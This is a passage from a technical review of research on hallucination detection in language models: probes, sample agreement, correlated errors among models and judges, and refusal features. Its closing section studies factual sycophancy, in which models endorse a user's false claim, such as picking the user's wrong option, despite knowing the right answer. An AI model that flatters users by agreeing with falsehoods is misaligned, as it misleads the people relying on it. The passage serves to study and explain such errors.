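where the sum covers the $N$ correct answers. This is a demanding threshold, since some correct answers fall below their own average. The unassociated group therefore includes errors that depend on the subject to some extent, but less than the average correct answer does.

The correct answer to each prompt is a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Cheang and colleagues left out questions about places because a city, a state and a country could all be right. The data therefore contains no cases quite like Obama's birthplace.

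| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual associations | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

In LLaMA-3-8B, 16% of the errors were associated hallucinations. A filter that removed every unassociated hallucination would raise accuracy from 29% to 71% among the remaining answers. Strong dependence on the subject is therefore good evidence that an answer to one of these questions is correct, but more than a quarter of the answers that passed the filter would still be wrong.

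### Detection and refusal

Cheang and colleagues tested how well several scores separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Score | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
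| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Mistral gave similar results. Its associated hallucinations had slightly higher probabilities than its correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.46. The best probe detects some signal that probability misses, but too little to be useful. At its middle threshold, the LLaMA probe caught 60% of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, the figures were 87% and 7.5%.

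The arrangement of the hidden states may explain why probes detect unassociated hallucinations more easily than associated ones. When little information about the subject reaches the last token, that token's hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, which many questions share. At layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B, the last-token states of unassociated hallucinations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another, compared with about 0.2 among associated hallucinations and among correct answers. A probe can learn to recognize the cluster of unassociated hallucinations, but associated hallucinations lie among the correct answers.

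The same difference affected attempts to train the model to refuse questions. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 hallucinations, with each false answer replaced by a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, while the model trained on associated hallucinations refused only 33% of new associated ones.

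The first of these models also refused 28% of the prompts that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so its refusals did not separate associated hallucinations from correct answers.

Associated hallucinations are more common in answers about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues grouped subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. The associated share of errors therefore rose from about 1% to 29%. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, a detector tested on obscure ones will perform better in testing than in use.

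### Does the sorting rule create the similarity?

Cheang and colleagues select associated hallucinations by how much blocking attention to the subject changes the output. Their finding that this attention matters as much for these errors as for correct answers therefore follows partly from the selection. They acknowledge this and point to two other interventions, corrupting the hidden states of the subject tokens and of the last token. Both changed the output about as much for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and less for unassociated hallucinations.

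This reply is weaker than it seems because its tests are not fully independent. Information about the subject can reach the last token only through attention, so an answer that changes when attention is blocked will usually also change when the subject's hidden state is corrupted. The last-token test is more independent, but it uses the same measure of change, which may partly reflect the model's certainty. A model that spreads its probability over many names may still spread it over much the same names after the intervention, while the output of a model that puts 90% on one name can change much more. If so, the rule tends to select confident errors, which would explain why probability fails to detect them.

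The probe results are harder to attribute to how the researchers chose the errors. If the last token's hidden state carried a strong signal of truth, a probe should have been able to learn it from 2,000 examples regardless of that choice, yet the AUROC was only 0.69. Some of that performance may even come from the selection, because the false answers had to pass the threshold and the correct ones did not. A fairer test would compare associated hallucinations only with correct answers that had the same divergence and certainty.

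*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids the sorting rule by building the associations into its data. The dataset describes 20,000 invented people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determines an attribute; otherwise the attribute is random. At $\rho = 0.9$, guessing from the surname is right at least nine times in ten, so training encourages a model to learn this shortcut.

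The researchers trained small models on these profiles and continued training an existing one, SmolLM2-1.7B. Some detectors worked well at $\rho = 0$, but certainty scores and probes became much worse as $\rho$ increased. Models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also refused less often. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't solve the problem.

For existing models, Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. They took the articles that mention the entities in a question or those in the model's answer, and calculated the share that mention both. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the tested models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, gave more consistent answers and stated more confidence when this overlap was high. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, most detectors were barely better than chance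 on the fifth of questions with the most overlap. This evidence is correlational, and questions with high overlap may differ in other ways, but the same pattern appears in larger models and without attention blocking.

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why confidence can't identify the exceptions to a strong pattern. If the label in one region of the input space is +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 otherwise, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that fits its training data perfectly and still generalizes well will output nearly 0.98 for new inputs in this region. Any confidence threshold below 0.98 therefore accepts all of the model's answers there, including the wrong answers for the 1% of inputs that are exceptions. The theorem doesn't imply that confident answers are usually wrong, since 99% of these are right.

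### Checking the answer against the question

*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports directions in the hidden state that indicate, before the model answers, whether it will recall a particular fact correctly, not just whether it knows the entity. This finding may be compatible with Cheang and colleagues' results despite the apparent conflict. When most errors are unassociated, as in their data, a detector can do well overall and still miss most of the associated ones.

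The timing of the measurement may also matter, because Cheang and colleagues' last-token probe reads the hidden state before the answer appears. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the answer's tokens in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. They call an answer question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. Question-anchored answers were more often correct and were about better-known subjects. For well-known facts, then, the flow of information from question to answer helps probes distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

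Luo and colleagues also took correct answers and replaced the subject of the question with one from another question. For question-anchored answers, this often changed the probes' predictions. But a randomly chosen subject usually has no association with the answer, so the altered pair is more like Brenda Johnston and Portland than Obama and Chicago. The test therefore doesn't show that a probe would detect a false answer that is strongly associated with the subject.

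### Known names and the default refusal

A model that recognizes a name is also less likely to decline the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders. These resemble transcoders but reconstruct a hidden state instead of imitating a layer's computation. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some of the autoencoders' features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

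Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question in a test set, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature led it to invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. The unknown-entity feature also made the heads that extract attributes attend less to the subject, so it acts directly on the recall pathway.

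*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to identify a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when the model responds to a user, and known-entity features suppress it. Claude answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it answers that it can't find a record of such a person. When the researchers strengthened the known-entity features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

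The mechanism can fail when the model has learned a name but not the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. Several known-entity features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. This looks like an associated hallucination, since Karpathy does have a connection with deep learning.

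The known-entity features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so the model's internal state differed from its state when recalling a well-known fact. One example can't show whether this difference reliably separates right answers from wrong ones. Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature in the older Gemma 2B, linked to text about undisclosed or unknown information, that distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

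Lindsey and colleagues think they have identified only part of the mechanism. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the unknown-name features did not make Claude refuse the Jordan question. They also selected their examples from the successful cases, and the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

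In November 2026, Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite default and normally attempts an answer. It refused 147 of 784 questions, all about events after its training data ended. One feature was active in every refusal and promoted the opening word "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei searched 32,768 autoencoder features and found no comparable marker of wrong answers, but the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states.

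Strengthening the refusal feature made all 30 of the wrong answers tested begin like refusals, but in about two-thirds of them the model still went on to give an answer. Pushing the hidden state in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the model could have correctly answered few of the questions it refused.

Kazei suggests that whether a model refuses or answers by default depends on the training that follows pretraining. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, so Kazei groups it with Gemma 2 and Claude as a model that refuses by default. Kazei inferred this from Llama's behaviour and did not look for known-entity features in it. If Qwen3-1.7B does answer by default, it can give a false answer without a known-entity feature suppressing a refusal. Lacking the fact is enough, unless something else in the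 question triggers a refusal.

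## Wrong answers repeated with confidence

Checks such as semantic entropy flag answers that change from one sample to the next, so they can't detect a mistake that a model repeats every time. How much this matters depends on how common such mistakes are and whether anything else reveals them. The relevant kinds of coherence are sample agreement and certainty, which usually occur together, though one can occur without the other.

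### Errors that survive 15 samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) record a model's greedy answer, which always takes the most probable token, and then draw 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even likelier. They call a wrong greedy answer a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples mean the same thing as it does, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

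The definition is strict, since an answer with a 95% chance in each draw appears in all 15 only 46% of the time. But the low temperature makes it less strict. If a model puts 80% probability on one single-token answer and 20% on another, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 94% and 6%, which raises the chance that all 15 samples give the first answer from 4% to 40%.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors was self-consistent. In the terms of Bayes' theorem, this is an increase in $w$, the share of wrong answers that are coherent.

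They then tested how well several scores separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

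Semantic entropy's fall from 0.88 to 0.46 follows almost entirely from the definition. If Tan and colleagues had computed it from the same samples that define these errors, every error would have had an entropy of 0, the best possible score. No correct answer could have beaten that, so the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.5. (They drew ten samples for the entropy, so the argument is only approximate.)

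The probe's fall from 0.92 to 0.79 is more informative, because it doesn't follow from the definition. An ordinary correctness probe apparently relies partly on detecting the model's uncertainty, and self-consistent errors show little of it. Some signal remains, though, since probes trained and tested on the same question set had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones, across four models and both question sets.

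Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause of these errors, but suggest misconceptions common in the training text or biases from later training. These errors may also include associated hallucinations, since sample agreement detected those poorly too.

### A second model's hidden states

Adding a second model partly repairs the probe. This model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer, and another probe scores the verifier's hidden state. Tan and colleagues then combine the two probes' scores, $s_M$ for the original model and $s_V$ for the verifier:

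$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

They choose the weight $\lambda$ on separate validation data. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, using Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87, recovering a little over half of the loss. Across all models and question sets, AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.08 for probes trained and tested on the same set.

They attribute this to models rarely sharing these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But that percentage is taken over all of those questions, including the ones Llama answered correctly, so it doesn't show how often the two models agree when both are wrong.

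The verifier's size also matters. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors in SciQ. Two verifiers with 3 billion parameters raised this only to 0.836 and 0.845, while Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight was $\lambda = 1$, which leaves out the first model's hidden states. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge rather than from the difference between the two models. In that case, a user could ask the larger model the question instead.

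### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

A model may repeat a wrong answer because it never learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it has learned the right one. They call these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended the work to more natural prompts.

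Both studies count a model as knowing a fact if six answers to the question all match the reference exactly, one decoded greedily and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Each prompt contains three solved examples before the question. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B passed this test on about two-thirds of TriviaQA questions and a third of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On nearly all the rest, none of the six answers matched.

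The researchers then asked the known questions again with different introductions. In one, a child wants help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob are preparing for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The later study added everyday requests and instructions to be accurate, which also caused errors. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" it answered "Arctic fox". Between 4% and 14% of the known answers became wrong, depending on the model, question set and type of introduction.

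The models were certain when they made between 9% and 43% of these errors. The studies measured certainty in three ways: the first token's probability, its lead over the second choice, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the cut-off for certainty was the value that best separated right from wrong answers in a balanced sample. By the first measure, Mistral-7B was certain in 18% of these errors on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions, but those cases made up only roughly 1% and 4% of the questions it knew.

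"Certain" is also too strong a word for some of these errors. In one test in the earlier study by Simhi and colleagues, the cut-off for Mistral-7B was a probability of only 0.5. The version trained to follow instructions gives stronger evidence, since about 20% of its errors in the same test had a probability of 0.9 or more. The certain errors also overlapped between introductions more than chance would predict. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the errors that were certain under either the child or the Alice-Bob introduction were certain under both, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

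Simhi and colleagues checked their knowledge test by steering the models. They computed the average difference between a model's internal states for right and wrong answers and added it to 48 attention heads while the model answered. Steering can't supply a missing fact, so it should help mainly when the answer is already stored in the model. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions classed as known and 5% to 7% on those classed as unknown. This supports the distinction between the two groups, but most errors on known questions remained, so it doesn't confirm that the answer was stored in each case. The comparison between the knowledge test and the later prompts is also flawed, because the test included three solved examples and the later prompts included one, so the number of examples changed along with the introduction.

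Repeating one prompt would miss many of these high-certainty errors, but varying the prompt would reveal them, because the model had answered correctly all six times under the original prompt. Probes trained on the model's hidden states caught more of these errors than certainty-based methods did, and caught even more when Simhi and colleagues added more of them to the training data.

Evidence from inside models also suggests that a model can represent the right answer but output a wrong one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked models with up to 14 billion parameters factual questions. In a substantial share of the failures, the first token of the right answer was easier to read from the middle layers than comparable wrong answers, yet the model output another token. Ruscio and Thompson then raised the right token's support in the final hidden state to the level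 typical of correct answers. In most of the models, the right token then ranked first in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. The method requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can help explain errors but not detect them.

### A grid of consistency and confidence

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, classifies wrong answers by which detector could catch them. The name comes from the four cells of a grid:

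| | Answer changes between samples | Same answer in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: sample agreement can detect it | Entrenched: neither score can detect it |
| Low token probability | Confabulation: both scores can detect it | Knotted: token probability can detect it |

Self-consistent errors fall in the right-hand column, and those that also have a high probability are entrenched. A second model that judges the answer could in principle detect errors in any cell, including entrenched ones, provided it doesn't share the mistake.

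Chauhan tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with five samples per question. On TriviaQA, all three types of method were worse at detecting the errors of the two stronger models. The best measure of sample agreement had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3-8B but about 0.65 for the other two. The best token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.79 for Llama-3-8B and about 0.67 for the others, and the best judge had an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama-3-8B, 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Gemini.

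The grid also predicts that questions about obscure subjects lead to confabulation, and confabulation was the most common cell for these questions, with 38% to 50% of answers. But for GPT-4o and Gemini, about 30% of the answers were in the entrenched cell. Chauhan suggests that a model asked for an unknown person's occupation may settle on a common one, such as "politician", and repeat it confidently. The percentages are of all answers, not only wrong ones, so some of these confident answers may have been right.

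The clearest failure came on 500 unanswerable SelfAware questions. The right response is to decline, but the three models invented an answer 88% to 93% of the time. No score had an AUROC above 0.59 for any model. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores did worse than chance. The probability the model assigned to its own answer being true had an AUROC of 0.33, compared with 0.68 on TriviaQA.

Chauhan argues that every method based on the output must fail here, because the model repeats a confident invention and the judges lack the same knowledge. For Llama-3-8B, 62% of responses were in the entrenched cell. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini, 72% and 71%, are much weaker evidence. The agreement measure for these two models counted exact matches between samples, and it was 0 for every response. The cut-off still put all of them in the "same answer" column, so the result doesn't show whether the inventions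 were consistent. The AUROCs may also be low because a refusal is an unusual kind of correct answer, and scores designed for factual answers may rate refusals badly.

Chauhan also trained a probe on Llama-3-8B's hidden states, using right and wrong answers from TriviaQA. At the last layer, the AUROC was 0.72 on TriviaQA but 0.44 on SelfAware. That test used a compressed version of the model, and a repeat at full precision gave 0.43. Earlier layers did somewhat better (0.63 at layer 8 and 0.61 at layer 24), except for layer 16, which was at chance (0.47). After correction for testing four layers, only the layer 8 result was distinguishable from chance. This suggests at most a weak signal of error in the middle of the network. The estimates are rough because Llama-3-8B declined only 36 of the 500 questions, and a probe trained on SelfAware had only 18 correct responses in its training data.

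### How much of the error is scattered

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its *error-incoherence*. For a set of questions $q_i$, this is:

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \left(\mathrm{Bias}(q_i)^2 + \mathrm{Variance}(q_i)\right)}$$

The paper's main results use a version based on the KL divergence. A version based on squared error gave similar results and is easier to follow. It represents each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. If a model gets a two-option question wrong in a share $w$ of samples, its squared bias is $2w^2$, its variance is $2w(1-w)$ and its total error is $2w$. Dividing the variance by the total error gives an error-incoherence of $1-w$. A model that is wrong every time scores 0, and one that is wrong in a tenth of its samples scores 0.9.

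With more than two options, wrong answers can also differ from one another, but this has a limited effect on error-incoherence. A model that never picks the right one of four options and spreads its choices evenly over the other three has an error-incoherence of only 1/3. In this version, a value above 1/2 is possible only if the model sometimes gives the right answer, so high error-incoherence is a good sign for anyone who plans to sample repeatedly.

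The rise in error-incoherence with longer reasoning could reflect difficulty, since models reason for longer on harder questions. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues compared samples for the same question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, all released in 2025. The longer half of the samples had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar. Coding agents showed the same pattern when they took more actions than usual on a task. Allowing a model more reasoning did not have this effect, and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long response may therefore be more a sign that something has gone wrong than the cause.

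The effect of model size varied by task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easier MMLU questions, which fits the counts by Tan and colleagues on short factual questions, but their errors were not more consistent on the hardest MMLU questions. In small transformers that Hägele and colleagues trained to imitate an algorithm for minimizing a function, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so the remaining errors became more scattered. As models grow, sample agreement is therefore likely to become a less useful sign of correctness on short factual questions before it does on hard problems with many steps. This also depends on the training objective, because Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives suited their tasks and expect bias to dominate where an objective is badly specified.

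### Why more samples don't help

A model's samples can agree on a wrong answer simply because the model is likely to give that answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement this explains, using GPT-4.1 data with several runs per question and 50 samples per run. For each run in which the most common answer was wrong, they used the model's other runs on the same question to estimate how likely it was to give each answer. They then simulated independent samples with those probabilities and compared their agreement with that of the actual run.

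For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions and 59% to 78% on AIME, where the answer is a number. For five open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both benchmarks. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different procedure, so Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the model or the procedure explains the difference.

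When a model consistently favors a wrong answer, taking more samples can be misleading. If it gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, a vote among three samples may still pick the right answer by luck, but a vote among a thousand will almost certainly pick the wrong one, by a margin wide enough to look like strong evidence. Agreement among samples still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones on average in these data, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85.

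### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If one model's samples all share its preferences, a natural remedy is to ask several models. Liu (2026) argues for this in *LLMs as a Jury*. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. A panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then solved the problem independently, and Liu selected the solution that matched the panel's most common answer. On AIME 2024, this method was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible with those solutions. A majority vote among the 12 solutions was right 36.7% of the time, a difference of only six problems out of 30.

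Different models' errors were less alike, but not independent. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. On GPQA-Diamond, the panel's advantage was only 2.6 points (35.9% against 33.3%), which is within the noise. Both scores are suspiciously low. GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model, scored about 75% on this benchmark in the experiments on late-settling tokens. Liu's set-up may therefore have lowered the models' scores, and the panel's gains may be different when the models perform normally.

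Some errors survive even a unanimous panel. When all four models agreed, they were right on 99.5% of the problems in MATH-500 but on only 76.9% in GPQA-Diamond and 70.2% in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. On 14.3% of all MMLU-Pro questions, the whole panel gave the same wrong answer. Liu derives a formula for this share. Let $a$ be the average accuracy of $M$ models, $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, and $s$ the chance that a model that errs picks the most tempting wrong answer:

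$$P(\text{same wrong answer}) = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

If four models are each right 70% of the time, with $s = 0.5$, and their errors are independent, all four will give the same wrong answer on 0.05% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.47, the share is 0.7%, or 14 times as high. With the same correlation and only one possible wrong answer, $s$ is 1 and the share is 11%.

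Larger surveys suggest that tempting wrong answers are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models and questions with up to ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

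These figures don't contradict the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found. If the second model is wrong on 30% of the first model's self-consistent errors and gives the same answer on a third of those, the overlap is 10%. Agreement above chance also doesn't prove that the models learned the same falsehood. One wrong option may look more plausible than the others, so models that don't know the answer tend to guess it.

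Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges that pick the better of two responses. The judges came from five open models with two styles of prompt each, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts $n$ correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

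For these ten judges it gives about 3.5. The number describes how precisely the votes measure an average, not how accurate their majority is.

Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs of responses, but their errors had a 0.56 correlation, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single judge.

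Some of this correlation may come from wrong reference labels, because judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong on the same pairs. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently makes a real mistake on 5% of the pairs. The measured correlation between their errors would then be 0.33, even though their real mistakes are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among their open judges, but those judges were much less accurate, so a few wrong labels accounted for only a small share of their measured errors.

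The errors of strong and weak judges were nearly uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding the five open models, with one prompt each, to six strong judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strong judges from different companies still did better without the others. Judges can be independent because their mistakes are unrelated, even if they make many of them, as weak judges do.

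The two sides of the debate mostly tested different kinds of question. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that err independently rarely give the same one, and Liu's panel never agreed on a wrong AIME answer. When judges choose between two responses, only one choice is wrong, so any two judges that err will agree. Agreement between different models is therefore much better evidence that a calculated number is correct than that a choice between two responses is.

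## Sycophantic answers

A model can also show *factual sycophancy*, which means endorsing a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. For example, a model might name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked directly, but answer "Sydney" if the user adds "I think it's Sydney". Since the model has learned the right answer, its computation might contain some trace of a conflict between that answer and the user's claim. Researchers have proposed two accounts of factual sycophancy, which differ on whether there is such a conflict.

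On the override account, the model arrives at "Canberra" as usual, and late layers then replace it with the user's answer, "Sydney". Layer agreement should therefore be low, and the logit lens should rank "Canberra" first before the late layers. On the updating account, the model treats the user's claim as evidence, much as it would treat a sentence from a textbook. The claim then shapes the computation before the model settles on an answer, so the layers may agree on "Sydney" as closely as they agree on a correct answer. The wrong answer would be dishonest on the override account, but it could be an honest mistake on the updating account.

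### A right answer that never takes the lead

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for the override account in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They gave seven models with about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" that always named a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average. This figure overstates sycophancy because it includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway. Random guessing would match the user's option 25% of the time.

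To find where the answer changes, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to read a logit $l$ for each of the four options at every layer. They then rescaled the logits into a *decision score*:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

Here $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the four logits, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Logits of 2, 5, 3 and 1 give scores of 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0. Logits of 2.00, 2.03, 2.01 and 1.99 give the same scores, so the measure shows which option leads but not how far apart the logits are.

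In Llama 3.1 8B, the right option and the user's option had similar scores through layer 10 and separated between layers 16 and 19. The right option pulled ahead when the prompt left out the user's opinion, and the user's option pulled ahead when the prompt included it. If late layers were overriding a finished answer, the right option should have led first and then fallen behind. Wang and colleagues observe that the model never forms a strong preference for the right answer when the prompt contains the opinion. They call this an override of learned knowledge, but the results fit the updating account at least as well.

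Their second measure is the KL divergence between the lens readings for the plain prompt, $P^{\ell}$, and for the prompt with the opinion, $Q^{\ell}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{\ell} \,\|\, Q^{\ell}) = \sum_j P^{\ell}(j)\log\frac{P^{\ell}(j)}{Q^{\ell}(j)}$$

The difference stayed near zero until the final layers and then rose sharply. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a second stage, in which the model's deeper representations shift towards the user's view. However, the lens recovers little information from early layers, so it could miss a difference there.

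The paper places Llama's peak divergence around layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32, the last layer, in another. Its intervention used layer 32. Copying in the hidden state from the plain prompt reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap produced sycophantic answers to plain prompts. But a hidden state from the last layer already contains a nearly finished answer, so these swaps don't show where the computation shifted away from the correct answer.

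### The opinion arrives before the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (2026) located the effect of the user's opinion more precisely. Chen, Ying and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions about science, medicine and engineering. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user suggested a wrong option.

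In Llama-3.1-8B, the lens gave all four options about 25% until layer 16. After that, the right answer rose sharply for plain prompts and the user's answer rose sharply for prompts with an opinion. The researchers then copied the last token's hidden state from the plain run into the opinion run, one layer at a time. With $\Delta$ for the logit of the original answer minus that of the user's answer, they measured how much of the original lead returned:

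$$\bar{\Delta}(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

A value of 0 means swapping hidden states had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. As a control, the researchers exchanged the letters of the right option and a wrong one, which changes the correct letter without adding an opinion. Swapping hidden states had almost no effect before layer 17 in the control, but its effect began around layer 12 in the opinion run. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and it biases the retrieval. On these questions, late layers do not seem to override a right answer that the model has already retrieved.

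Chen and colleagues traced the user's opinion to a set of early attention heads. Probes could read the user's answer from these heads' output but could hardly read the right answer. Heads in later layers carried whichever answer the model went on to give. Turning off a few of the early heads removed most of Llama's sycophancy and lowered its accuracy on plain questions only slightly. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads. The early heads do more than copy a word, since eight of the ten most important ones were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming it.

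Persuasive passages seem to work in a similar way. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3, one attention head in layer 17 had the largest effect on whether persuasion succeeded. This head copies whichever option it attends to, and its output falls into one of four clusters, one per option. Successful persuasion moved the output directly from the right option's cluster to the wrong option's, without a gradual rise in uncertainty. The model selects a persuaded answer by the same copying operation as any other, so its computation at this stage is highly regular. However, the finding is limited to multiple-choice questions, and a head that copies option letters may be unable to represent doubts about their content. Signs of conflict could exist elsewhere in the network.

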